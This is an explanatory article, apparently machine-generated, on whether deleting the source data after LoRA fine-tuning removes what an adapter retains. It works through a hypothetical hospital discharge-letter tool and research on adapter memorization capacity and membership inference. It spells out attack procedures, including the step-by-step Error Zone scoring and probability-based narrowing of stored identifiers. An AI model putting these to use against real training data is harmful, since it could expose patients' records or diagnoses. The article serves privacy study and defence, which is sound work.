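# Does Deleting the Source Data After Fine-Tuning Remove What the Adapter Has Retained?

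## What is left when the training files are deleted after fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller set of documents so that it does a particular job better. Organisations often fine-tune on private documents, such as medical records or customer correspondence, and often promise to destroy them afterwards. Training also produces the model's new weights, a file of numbers that can stay in use for years after the documents are deleted and may still contain information about them.

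Suppose a hospital hires a software vendor to build a tool that drafts discharge letters, the summaries doctors write when a patient goes home. The vendor starts with a base model, a general-purpose language model with 7 billion weights that another company has trained. It then uses 5,000 of the hospital's old letters to train an adapter, a much smaller set of new weights that works alongside the base model's weights and leaves them unchanged. The adapter is the most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), with a rank, or size setting, of 16. Once the tool works, the vendor deletes the letters and signs a data-destruction attestation, a statement that it has destroyed the hospital's data. It keeps the adapter because the tool can't work without it.

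The case is invented but ordinary. In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar one with rank-16 LoRA adapters and 5,000 synthetic patient records.

### How a letter changes the adapter

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next in the letter, and the loss adds up how badly the model did:

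L = − Σ log p(token t | tokens before t)

*Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Savine, 2025), a study of LoRA adapters and medical case reports, uses this loss. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token at 0.001 adds about 6.9. At each gradient step, the software takes a few letters, computes which way a tiny change in each trainable weight would lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in that direction. With four letters per step and two passes through the 5,000 letters, the vendor takes 2,500 steps.

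LoRA restricts which weights can move. Most of a language model consists of large matrices, each of which multiplies an incoming list of numbers x to produce an outgoing one. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the paper that introduced the method, froze each such matrix W and added to it the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with

W + (a/r)BA

Here r is the rank and a is a fixed scaling constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, as many matrices in a 7-billion-weight model do, then at rank 16 B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. W holds 16.8 million weights, while A and B together hold 131,072. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) puts a rank-16 adapter across all the linear layers of such a model at about 40 million weights. At two bytes each, the file is 80 megabytes, which is tiny beside the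 base model but about five times the size of the letters. If a letter runs to 800 tokens, all 5,000 come to 4 million tokens, or roughly 16 megabytes of plain text.

Before training, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and the adapter does nothing. Everything it does later comes from the gradient steps. Their form follows from the chain rule. For one token position in one letter, let x be the numbers entering the layer, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers leaving it. The step pushes the two matrices in these directions:

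- B moves along −(a/r) g(Ax)ᵀ
- A moves along −(a/r) Bᵀg xᵀ

The term x depends on the words of the letter up to that point, and g depends on which word came next and how poorly the model had predicted it. On the very first step B is still zero, so the push on A vanishes and only B moves; after that both do. Under plain gradient descent, the finished B is simply the sum of these products, one for every token position in every pass, about eight million of them in the vendor's run. (The optimizers in everyday use rescale the steps, but they build them from the same ingredients.)

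At the model's output, the push on the correct token is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave it. A section heading that appears in every letter therefore soon contributes almost nothing, while a surname or an unusual drug contributes close to the maximum the first time it appears. But all 5,000 letters push on the same 40 million weights, and later steps can partly cancel earlier ones. No part of the adapter file belongs to one patient, and nobody could read the letters by opening it.

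### Why deleting the letters changes no weight

Write the training run as a function:

adapter = T(letters, base model, random choices)

The random choices include the starting values of A and the order in which the letters arrive. The vendor evaluates T once. Suppose the run finishes on Friday and the vendor deletes the letters on Monday. The deletion changes no weights, because the adapter file doesn't refer back to the letters and using the adapter doesn't require reading them again. The file's checksum would be the same before and after. Anyone who could use the adapter to answer a question about the letters on Friday can answer it by the same method on Tuesday.

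Deleting the training files does not change what the adapter holds, but how much it holds depends on the training. If the vendor had set the learning rate to zero, B would have stayed at zero and the adapter would hold nothing about any patient. After hundreds of passes over the data, the adapter might reproduce letters word for word. People who defend a destruction statement by saying that weights are "only statistical patterns" are making a claim about how much the adapter retained. That claim could be true of a given adapter, but it needs evidence about the adapter, and the deletion log contains none.

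Deleting the training files still removes the readable copy. While those files exist, anyone who gets into the vendor's storage can open a letter and read its full, accurate text, including the name at the top, without any technical skill. Anything recovered through the adapter will usually be partial, and whoever recovers it may be unable to tell real details from invented ones.

Deletion also prevents the vendor from resuming fine-tuning on the letters or training another model on them. Further training could increase what the model memorizes. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked models through fine-tuning on student essays, invented job applications and clinical cases. Memorization of the sensitive details kept rising after the models reached their best performance on unseen examples, and levelled off only at roughly ten times that much training.

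### The other copies

Both benefits depend on the vendor having deleted every copy, and a fine-tuning run scatters copies widely. What usually survives the deletion of the original folder:

- tokenised copies, the letters as lists of token numbers, which the base model's own vocabulary turns back into text
- backups of the vendor's storage from before the deletion
- checkpoints, versions of the adapter that the software saved at intervals during training
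- optimizer state, the running averages of past gradients that a paused run needs in order to resume
- the adapter
- merged weights, a full copy of the model with (a/r)BA permanently added to each W
- sample logs, the example inputs and outputs that engineers record to see how a run is going
- other models that someone has trained on the adapter's outputs

Tokenised copies and backups are still source data, in another format or another place. Everything from the checkpoints down is a derived artifact: something computed from the letters that outlives them. (A log that quotes a letter word for word is arguably both.)

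Ordinary software creates most of these automatically. The AI company Hugging Face publishes the libraries that many engineers use for this work. Its *Cache management* explains that its data library keeps converted datasets in a separate cache from the downloaded files, with a separate clean-up command. In a forum thread, *Dataset map() creates lot of cache files*, a user with a 1.5-gigabyte file complains that the cache grows with every processing step, and the reply confirms that each step writes its result to disk. According to Hugging Face's *Trainer features*, the training library saves checkpoints at regular intervals, keeps all of them unless the user sets a limit, and restores the optimizer state from them when a run resumes. That state is larger than the adapter because, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) describes, training maintains an average gradient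 and an average squared gradient for each trained weight. For the vendor's adapter, that means 80 million further numbers, all computed from the letters.

Commercial services also delete training data separately from what training produces. Fireworks, a company that fine-tunes models for customers, lets them delete a dataset as soon as the job completes. It keeps intermediate checkpoints and logs for 30 days unless the customer requests earlier deletion, according to Fireworks' *Secure Training*. Fireworks also offers a service in which the customer uploads no file and sends only batches of tokens, which Fireworks acknowledges are customer data and does not retain as a dataset. That customer could truthfully say that the vendor has no training file, but the checkpoints would retain just as much as if one had been uploaded. At OpenAI, deleting a fine-tuned model requires a separate command,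 which only users with the owner role can run, according to OpenAI's *Delete a fine-tuned model*.

Models trained on the adapter's outputs are the hardest item to judge, because they may never have been trained on the original letters. The evidence is mixed. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained small "student" translation models on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The students reproduced more of the teacher's original training data than models of the same size trained on that data directly, with 3.4% more exact matches and 57% more on a measure of extractable text. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for general language models. Of 1,955 examples that the teacher had memorized and an ordinarily trained model had not, the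 student memorized 18. The tasks differ, and neither experiment used clinical text, so a vendor that has trained a second model on the drafting tool's letters cannot assume either result.

### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

Memorization means information in the weights that is specific to particular training examples, beyond what learning the task requires. One exact version, which Savine takes from earlier work, is counterfactual:

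mem(x) = (average performance on x of models trained with x) − (average performance on x of models trained without x)

If models that saw one patient's letter predict it far better than models that saw only other patients' letters, the difference is memorization. Measuring it this way takes many training runs. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use only two. They split the records into halves, train a model on each half, and subtract one model's log-probability for a token from the other's. Whatever both models learned cancels out. If the model that saw the letter gives the patient's drug a probability of 0.5 and the other model gives it 0.005, the gap is ln 100, or about 4.6, and most of it must come from the letter.

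Extraction is the recovery of exact or near-exact training text from a model. In a typical attempt, an attacker supplies the opening of a letter and checks whether the model continues with the rest. The US standards agency notes in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems (NIST, 2025) that attackers who know more can extract more. But producing a string does not by itself prove that the model memorized it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that people can coax a model into producing almost any string, and that a model can correctly answer a sum it has never seen.

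Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, or a good guess at it, and learns only whether it was included. The simplest test is to compute the model's loss on the record and infer membership if the loss is below a threshold, since training lowers the loss on what the model has seen. Membership alone can be a serious disclosure. NIST gives the example of a study of patients with a rare disease, where being in the data reveals the diagnosis. The same would be true of a set of letters from one hospital's cancer ward.

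How well these attacks work depends on what the attacker can access. A doctor using the drafting tool sees only generated text. A developer who calls the model through a programming interface may also see token probabilities, which are enough to run the loss test. NIST lists withholding these probabilities among the measures that make some attacks less effective. Someone with the adapter file and a copy of the base model can generate as much text as they like, read every probability, and switch the adapter off to see what the base model would have predicted without fine-tuning on the letters. Savine lists this comparison among the ways to improve a membership test. The vendor has this access for as long as it keeps the file, as does anyone who steals or inherits it.

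### Learning the task and storing the letters

To be useful, the adapter has to retain how the hospital lays out a letter, which abbreviations its doctors use, and what follow-up usually goes with a hip replacement. None of that identifies a patient. But the adapter learns the layout and a patient's address through the same gradient steps, and the loss is calculated the same way for both.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that a model first learns what the examples share and then, if training continues, fits what is peculiar to each. In one experiment, they trained models to fill in a "portal number" for each of many fictitious job applicants, where the number followed from details in the application by a rule the text never stated. When the rule was easy, the models worked it out within a few passes over the data and memorized almost nothing. When the rule was too hard to learn, the models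 could lower the loss only by tying each number to the applicant's name, and they did so. In a discharge letter, a model can predict a standard dose from the diagnosis, but it has no rule for deriving a telephone number.

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of a 9-billion-weight model on 378,035 notes from family doctors, then prompted it with appointment details such as a patient's name, date of birth and last visit. They counted the generated tokens that matched that patient's real notes in runs of at least 30. Of the matching tokens, 36% were template text such as "Negative for chest pain, shortness of breath", so counting every match as a leak overstates the harm. The other 64% were potentially revealing.

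How much the vendor's adapter retains depends on the training run and has to be tested. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found more memorization with smaller training sets, larger gradient steps and longer training. Zhao and colleagues planted 100 fabricated patients among their synthetic records, each with an invented drug name that occurred nowhere else, and repeated some of them up to 64 times. Ordinary fine-tuning, which the vendor used, performed best on unseen records but ranked near the bottom for privacy. Leakage generally rose with repetition, and a hospital whose patients return every few months has roughly this kind of repetition in its letters. Removing names and addresses beforehand barely helped, because the drug names stayed in.

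If a vendor questions the adapter about several patients and gets nothing, that is only weak evidence that the information is gone, because information that a model does not output when asked can remain recoverable by other means. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning reawakens private information in language models, therefore treats a low recovery rate as a fact about behaviour, which does not establish whether the information is gone or still intact.

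## How much information can an adapter hold?

Some researchers have studied how much information an adapter can hold, regardless of what it outputs when questioned. An 80-megabyte adapter can hold at most 80 megabytes of information, but the letters total only 16 megabytes, so this limit does not rule out the adapter retaining all of them. Gradient steps may also be unable to fill all 16 bits of a weight with information about the training data. Tan and colleagues measured the practical limit by training adapters on text that a model can predict only by memorizing it.

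### Measuring storage with random text

The loss alone doesn't show whether a model has learned how discharge letters usually go or stored one particular letter. Random text separates the two because it has no patterns to learn. Tan and colleagues built training sequences of 64 tokens, picking each token uniformly at random from a set of 2,048. Each token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits to encode, so a sequence takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Even a model that knew exactly how the researchers generated the sequences would need 704 bits, on average, to encode one it had not seen. If a model needs fewer for a training sequence, the difference must come from its weights.

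The number of bits a model needs for a sequence s is the codelength:

ℓ(s) = − Σ log₂ p(token t | tokens before t)

This is the training loss from the previous section with the logarithm in base 2. The memorized bits are the shortfall:

m(s) = max(0, 704 − ℓ(s))

The formula never gives a value below zero because a pretrained model expects ordinary language, so it starts out worse than a uniform guess. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, needed 1,068 bits per random sequence before training. An adapter that only learns to expect random tokens lowers that number towards 704, and none of this reduction counts as memory in the formula.

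Adding up m(s) over the whole training set gives the total the adapter has stored. The researchers then trained on larger and larger sets. The total rises until the adapter is full and then levels off, and the highest total is the estimate of capacity. For a rank-1 adapter with about 550,000 weights on Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tan and colleagues found the following after 16,000 training steps:

| Random sequences offered | Bits offered | Share stored | Bits stored per weight |
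|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.56 million | 98% | 1.01 |
| 1,600 | 1.13 million | 93% | 1.91 |
| 3,200 | 2.25 million | 54% | 2.22 |
| 6,400 | 4.51 million | 0% | 0 |

The zero in the last row is an artefact of the formula. With that many sequences, training lowered the codelengths, but none fell below 704 in the time allowed.

LoRA adapters on a small test model stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable weight, and those on Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5. Full fine-tuning of the small model stored 3.95. Morris and colleagues found a similar figure, about 3.6 bits per weight, when they trained whole models from scratch on the same kind of random text. When they increased the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits, the average rose only from 3.51 to 3.83.

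Other set-ups give lower figures. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) puts the limit at 2 bits per weight for factual knowledge, such as a country's capital. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per weight from a random-label test modelled on that of Morris and colleagues. So 2 bits per weight is a reasonable working figure for an adapter, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two either way.

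### Rank, placement and training length

An adapter's number of weights grows in proportion to its rank, but its storage capacity may not. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on invented phone books and false facts, using two models with 8 billion weights. Higher-rank adapters stored more before accuracy fell, but the amount stored per weight peaked at a low rank and then declined.

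Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, fitted a formula to similar experiments, also on 8-billion-weight models:

reduction in loss = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b

Here r is the rank, ℓ is the length of the text to be memorized, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data, with C, α and β positive. The loss therefore falls further with a higher rank and less with a longer text. The formula fitted closely for random tokens, ordinary prose and phone books. It predicts loss rather than the number of bits stored, so it gives no capacity to compare with that of Tan and colleagues.

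How much an adapter retains depends on the training method. In the same experiments, a rank-64 adapter on a single layer of Llama 3.1 recalled 59% of the phone numbers exactly after ordinary training. With a modified method that concentrated on the tokens the model was still getting wrong, it recalled all of them. An adapter that seems full after ordinary training may therefore be able to hold more.

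An adapter's capacity also depends on which of the model's matrices it modifies. A language model's layers contain attention matrices, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP matrices, which process each position separately. With the number of weights held equal, Tan and colleagues found that adapters on MLP matrices stored 1.5 times as much as adapters on attention matrices in the small model, and more than four times as much in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The attention adapters on Qwen were sensitive to the learning rate, so better tuning might narrow that gap. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines of when LoRA matches full fine-tuning, found that adapters on attention alone learned markedly worse. A vendor that adapts the MLP matrices to get a better drafting tool therefore also gets an adapter that can store more about patients.

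The base model's knowledge mattered little. Once the researchers let training adjust the overall scale of the model's outputs, an adapter could store more on a frozen model with random weights than on a pretrained one. Choosing a base model that knows nothing about medicine would therefore not limit what an adapter can store.

Longer training greatly increases how much the adapter stores, at least at first. In the 3,200-sequence run in the table, the adapter had stored 28% of the bits after 2,000 steps, 40% after 4,000 and 54% after 16,000. On the small models, which trained for far longer, the measured amount still grew by 2 to 7% between 128,000 and 256,000 steps. Each step covered 64 sequences, so the Qwen adapter went through its data 320 times in 16,000 steps, whereas the vendor's run passes over each letter twice.

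### Could the vendor's adapter hold 5,000 letters?

Tan and colleagues calculate that an adapter the size of the vendor's, with about 40 million weights at 2 bits each, can hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes of data that cannot be compressed further.

The letters take up 16 megabytes as plain text, but an adapter has to store only what the base model cannot already predict. A model's total loss on its first pass through a dataset gives an upper estimate of the bits needed to memorize it. According to Thinking Machines, that loss is usually around 1 bit per token. At that rate, the vendor's 4 million tokens would take about 4 million bits to memorize, or half a megabyte, which is a twentieth of the adapter's estimated capacity.

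Both assumptions behind that number may make the total too small. Real discharge summaries are often much longer than 800 tokens. In *A Hybrid Framework with Large Language Models for Rare Disease Phenotyping* (2024), the 331,794 summaries in the hospital database MIMIC-IV average 1,669 words, and the 52 in *CliniCIRCA* (2026) average 1,774 words, or 11,871 characters. The text may also be less predictable than 1 bit per token implies. In *LLMZip* (2023), a 7-billion-weight model compressed English to between 0.71 and 0.85 bits per character, depending on the text. Longer letters and less predictable text give larger totals:

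| Length of each letter | Assumed information | All 5,000 letters | Share of 10 megabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 tokens | 1 bit per token | 0.5 megabytes | 5% |
| 3,200 characters (about 800 tokens) | 0.85 bits per character | 1.7 megabytes | 17% |
| 11,871 characters | 0.85 bits per character | 6.3 megabytes | 63% |

Doctors' abbreviations and lists of test results probably compress worse than ordinary English, but the long letters would exceed the adapter's capacity only at about 1.35 bits per character. At the lower estimate of 0.8 bits per weight, the adapter would hold 4 megabytes, too little for the long letters but still several times what the short letters need.

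Lowering the rank offers limited protection. At rank 1 the same adapter has about 2.5 million weights, which at 2 bits each could hold 5 million bits, more than the 4 million in the short letters. The details that would harm a patient if leaked take far fewer bits to store than the letters. A telephone number of ten random digits is about 33 bits, so one for each of 5,000 patients comes to about 166,000 bits, or 0.2% of the rank-16 adapter's capacity.

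A vendor therefore cannot defend its destruction statement by arguing that the adapter is too small to contain the letters. Limited capacity will not force the adapter to keep only general patterns, either. Morris and colleagues found that models trained from scratch began to generalize when their data exceeded their capacity, and on most of these estimates the vendor's data is well below the adapter's capacity.

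### How much of the capacity fine-tuning uses

The useful part of fine-tuning often needs little capacity. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, compressed rank-16 adapters until they had lost a tenth of their improvement on unseen examples. For mathematics, the compressed adapters took up 0.41 bits per adapter weight on one 7-billion-weight model and 1.03 on a close relative. Each adapter has 40 million weights, so that is roughly 2 to 5 megabytes. These are upper limits, since a better compression method might need less. *Bits That Count*, a study of what models learn in training, found that a few bits from a single example can be enough when the base model already has the skill and only needs to be prompted into using it. Teaching a new skill takes orders of magnitude more.

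To measure how much an adapter retains about individual examples, Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million weights on 2,000 three-digit additions for three passes. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict a given answer token by token. Unlike random sequences, sums have no known codelength to measure against, so the researchers counted how many bits the adapter saved on the training answers and subtracted the saving on 2,000 unseen sums. The difference was 215 bits, compared with 22 for control adapters trained on other additions. That leaves about 193 bits specific to the training examples, or a tenth of a bit per sum. At 2 bits per weight, the adapter could hold over 4 million bits.

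The adapter stored so little because there was little to store, since the answer to a sum follows from the question. The base model already got 77% of the unseen sums right. Training the adapter raised this to about 95%, and nearly everything it learned about the training sums applied equally to others.

Private facts can't be inferred from the question. In another experiment, the researchers trained the same kind of adapter to answer questions about details in invented personnel records, such as a user's ID, with the answer included in the prompt. Among the training examples, they planted secrets whose answers appeared only as training targets. For example, one question was "What is the code of user80400?" and the answer was 49. Some secrets were random two-digit codes, which contain 6.6 bits each, and others were random eight-digit identifiers, which contain 26.4 bits each.

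Across all the planted secrets, supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits of the two-digit codes and 60% of the bits of the eight-digit identifiers. The 60% is an average, and the amount stored rose with the number of times an identifier appeared in the training set. The adapter stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits of an identifier that appeared once (and was therefore trained on three times), 18.9 bits after four appearances, and 23.8 after sixteen. The model's probability of producing a typical identifier rose from 1 in 90 million before training to about 1 in 4 million after one appearance, 1 in 180 after four, and 1 in 6 after sixteen.

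This agrees with the effect of repetition that Zhao and colleagues found in patient records. The comparison with the vendor's letters is loose because each letter contains hundreds of other tokens that affect the same weights.

### Why reinforcement learning stored none of the secrets

The researchers also trained the adapter with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that never shows the model the right answer. For each prompt, the model generates eight answers, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it begins with the correct answer and 0 if not. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. GRPO matched supervised fine-tuning on the ordinary questions in both experiments, but the adapter stored none of the bits of any secret.

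Supervised fine-tuning supplies the correct answer, so every gradient step pushes the model towards the right digits, however unlikely it thought them. Under GRPO, the model has to produce the right digits by chance before it can be rewarded for them. It never produced a correct eight-digit identifier during training, so all eight answers always scored 0 and none was reinforced over the others. Two-digit codes are easier to guess, but for a code planted 64 times, three passes with eight answers each gave 1,536 attempts, of which only between 0 and 10 were correct. The average codelength fell only from 9.1 to 8.9 bits, still worse than the 6.6 bits of a uniform guess among two-digit numbers.

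Thinking Machines made a related argument in 2025 that training only on one reward per answer supplies about 1 bit per answer, whereas a supervised example can supply about 1 bit per token. The addition experiment shows a limit of that argument. GRPO still stored about 57 bits specific to its training sums, because the model often guessed those answers correctly and rewarding a correct answer reinforces the whole number. Supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much at the same accuracy. Part of that gap may come from its learning rate, which was ten times higher, though changing the learning rate alone would not have made the model guess an eight-digit identifier.

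The result is reassuring for details that the base model would never guess, such as a record number, but less so for a common diagnosis. The vendor also cannot simply switch to GRPO, which needs an automatic way to score a drafted letter. If drafts are scored by how closely they match the patient's real letter, the reward carries information about the patient.

Both experiments also show why testing the finished tool would miss the difference. The supervised and GRPO adapters each answered 100% of the unseen personnel questions correctly, but only one had stored the secrets.

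### Limits of the measurements

The largest model in Tan and colleagues' capacity experiments had 1.5 billion weights, while the vendor's has 7 billion. Their figure of 2 bits per weight for an adapter of the vendor's size comes from rank-1 adapters. The vendor's adapter has rank 16, and Back and colleagues' results give some reason to expect less storage per weight as rank rises. However, the measured capacity was still rising when training stopped, so the true figure could be higher. Tan and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds, so a vendor could not cite 10 megabytes as an upper limit in an attestation.

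Their comparison of supervised fine-tuning with GRPO used one model with half a billion weights and two synthetic tasks. The vendor also cannot use the method to get an exact count for its own adapter. Random sequences have a known codelength of 704 bits, but nobody knows how many bits a real discharge letter would need under a model that had learned everything about such letters without seeing that one. The vendor would have to compare the letters with similar ones it had kept out of training, as the researchers did with the sums.

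An adapter can also store information about its training text that nobody can extract word for word. Xu and colleagues point out that a model generating its most probable token at each step is certain to reproduce a token only if it gives that token a probability above 0.5. One low-probability token early in a passage can make everything after it diverge from the original, and they found adapters with an average loss near zero that reproduced almost none of the text. Morris and colleagues could not extract any training text from some models, yet membership inference on those models scored 0.97 out of 1.

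Someone who can read the model's probabilities can sometimes recover information that the adapter has only partly stored. If the adapter gives the correct eight-digit identifier a probability of 1 in 180, the model will probably answer wrongly when asked for it. But at most 180 identifiers can have a probability that high, so the correct one would be among the model's 180 likeliest answers, out of 90 million possibilities.

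## What can be inferred about the training data from the adapter?

An adapter can reveal facts about the letters it was trained on even if it never reproduces one. Someone who has a copy of a patient's letter can test whether the vendor trained on it. Even without a letter, someone with the adapter and the public base model can try to work out what kind of documents the vendor used, which collection they came from and in what proportions.

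### Why the loss test confuses easy letters with training letters

After the vendor deletes its copies of the letters, the hospital still has the originals, and the patient and the family doctor may each have a copy. Anyone who obtains one of these and can run the adapter can attempt membership inference.

The loss test flags a letter as training data if the model's loss on it is low, but predictable wording can also make the loss low. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* that an easy text the model has never seen can have a lower loss than a difficult one from its training data.

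Take two letters, with invented figures for the loss per token:

| Letter | Base model alone | With the adapter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine knee replacement, not in the training data | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Rare metabolic disorder, in the training data | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The loss test ranks these letters the wrong way round because 0.6 is lower than 1.4. Comparing each letter's loss with its loss under the base model ranks them correctly. The loss on the knee letter also fell a little, because the adapter had learned the hospital's layout from the other letters.

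*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025), a study of membership inference against LoRA adapters, notes that an adapter's metadata usually names its base model, so anyone with the adapter can make this comparison.

Researchers report the results of such tests in two ways. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen other text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate is the share of training texts that the test identifies at a threshold that wrongly flags only 1% of other texts.

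AUC and the share of training passages identified at a low false-positive rate can give very different impressions of how well a test works. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, trained a LoRA adapter for Llama-2, a model with 7 billion weights, on 10,000 passages from AG News, a collection of short news items. The loss test had an AUC of 0.691, and comparison with the base model raised it to 0.844. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the comparison identified only 3.8% of the training passages, against 1.6% for the plain loss test.

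A low false-positive rate matters because most of the letters an attacker tests may not have been used in training. Suppose the attacker has letters for 100,000 patients and the vendor trained on the letters of 5,000 of them. A test with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 950 of the other 95,000 patients. If it also identified 3.8% of the patients whose letters were used, it would correctly flag 190, so five out of six flags would be wrong.

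### The Error Zone score

Averaging the loss over a whole text discards much of the evidence that the text was in the training data. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the loss on each token before and after fine-tuning a model with 2.8 billion weights. Loss fell by an average of 0.393 for training texts and 0.331 for other texts. It hardly changed on most tokens, but in both groups it fell sharply on a few terms typical of the subject. One such term can change a text's average by more than membership in the training data does.

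Ilić and his co-authors look only at the positions where the fine-tuned model still gets the next token wrong. They calculate the Error Zone (EZ) score as follows:

1. Run the text through the fine-tuned model and the base model, and record the probability that each gives to the actual next token at every position.
2. Keep only the error positions, where the fine-tuned model's most probable token is not the actual one.
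3. At each of these, compute the shift δ = ln(probability with fine-tuning) − ln(probability under the base model).
4. Add up the positive shifts to get P, and add up the sizes of the negative shifts to get N.
5. Divide: EZ = P / N. A high score suggests that the text was in the training data.

Wrong predictions are useful for inferring the training data because gradients are largest for tokens that the model predicts poorly. Training on a text strongly raises the correct token's probability at these positions, often without making it the model's first choice.

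In the table, the vendor trained on letter A but not on letter B. The probabilities are invented, and at every position some other token is more probable than the correct one.

| Letter | Correct token | Base model | With the adapter | Shift δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (in training) | drug name | 0.01 | 0.05 | +1.61 |
| A | surname | 0.002 | 0.006 | +1.10 |
| A | follow-up interval | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.29 |
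| B (not in training) | drug name | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.69 |
| B | ward | 0.08 | 0.04 | −0.69 |
| B | follow-up interval | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.29 |

For letter A, P is 1.61 + 1.10 = 2.71 and N is 0.29, so the score is about 9.4. For letter B, P is 0.69 and N is 0.98, so the score is about 0.7. The loss test would wrongly choose letter B, since the loss over the three tokens is 10.0 for letter A and 6.7 for letter B. The adapter's first guess is wrong at all six positions, so someone who read only its answers would see no difference between the letters.

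The EZ score divides P by N instead of subtracting N from P, so a text doesn't score high merely because all its probabilities move a lot. For example, shifts of 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 add up to 0.2, and shifts ten times as large add up to 2.0, but both sets have an EZ score of 3.

The exact formula matters less than the choice of positions and base model. In trials on GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the share of positive shifts did slightly better than the ratio (an AUC of 0.904 against 0.895). Scoring the correctly predicted positions instead lowered the AUC to 0.797. Replacing the true base model with a smaller related model lowered it to 0.789, and using a randomly initialised model lowered it to 0.591.

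Computing the score takes one run of each text through each model and needs no training. The score is least reliable for texts of unusual length. In one test with texts of varying length, the training texts it missed averaged 430 tokens, compared with 354 for all training texts, and the texts it wrongly flagged as training data averaged 94. Most of the experiments used 128-token passages, which are much shorter than a discharge letter, so the results may not fully apply to such letters.

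### Full fine-tuning compared with LoRA

Ilić and his co-authors also compared full fine-tuning with rank-16 LoRA on the same models and data. They trained each model on 10,000 passages from XSum, a collection of news articles, for up to three passes, and kept the version with the lowest loss on separate validation text. These are the shares of training passages that the EZ score identified:

| Model | Training | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
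|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | full | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-2 | LoRA | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | full | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-2-XL | LoRA | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | full | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Llama-2 | LoRA | 17.6% | 4.3% |

LoRA leaked much less at every size, but its advantage shrank from a factor of 55 on the smallest model to a factor of 6 on the largest, which is the same size as the vendor's. In the example of 100,000 patients, an attack with the last row's rates would correctly flag 880 training letters and wrongly flag 950 others. At the stricter threshold, it would flag 215 correctly and 95 wrongly, so the attacker would miss most patients but could be fairly confident about the few hundred flagged.

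The comparison holds the model and the data constant, but it doesn't show that the models learned as much from one kind of training as from the other. The GPT-2-XL and Llama-2 runs used the same learning rate for both, and part of the gap may arise because the adapters learned less overall.

Results for LoRA also vary greatly with the text. On Llama-2, the EZ score identified 9.4% of training passages from WikiText (encyclopedia articles), 17.6% from XSum and 46.7% from AG News. At the AG News rate, an attacker would correctly flag 2,335 of the 5,000 training patients, again with 950 mistakes. For abstracts of medical papers, the closest of these texts to hospital letters, the share ranged from 4.6% to 46.4% across three LoRA-tuned models, so the vendor can't take a figure for its own adapter from these results.

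Larger training sets make each text harder to detect. With a LoRA adapter on a model of 1.5 billion weights, the AUC of the EZ score fell from 0.870 with 10,000 training texts to 0.724 with 250,000. The vendor has only 5,000 letters, fewer than in either of those tests. Longer training makes texts easier to detect. On a fully fine-tuned GPT-2-XL with 1,000 training texts, the score identified 54.1% of them after one pass and 90.2% after three.

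### A measured rate is a lower limit

Some earlier researchers concluded that LoRA adapters were safe from membership inference. Ran and colleagues attribute this conclusion partly to the attacks those researchers used. One influential study had tried only one attack, and most existing methods ignored the base model. Ran and colleagues tested fifteen attacks, including five they built by adding a comparison with the base model to existing methods. Against LoRA-tuned Llama-2, trained cautiously to avoid overfitting, the AUC reached 0.765 on AG News, 0.721 on a set of chat conversations and 0.775 on medical exam questions.

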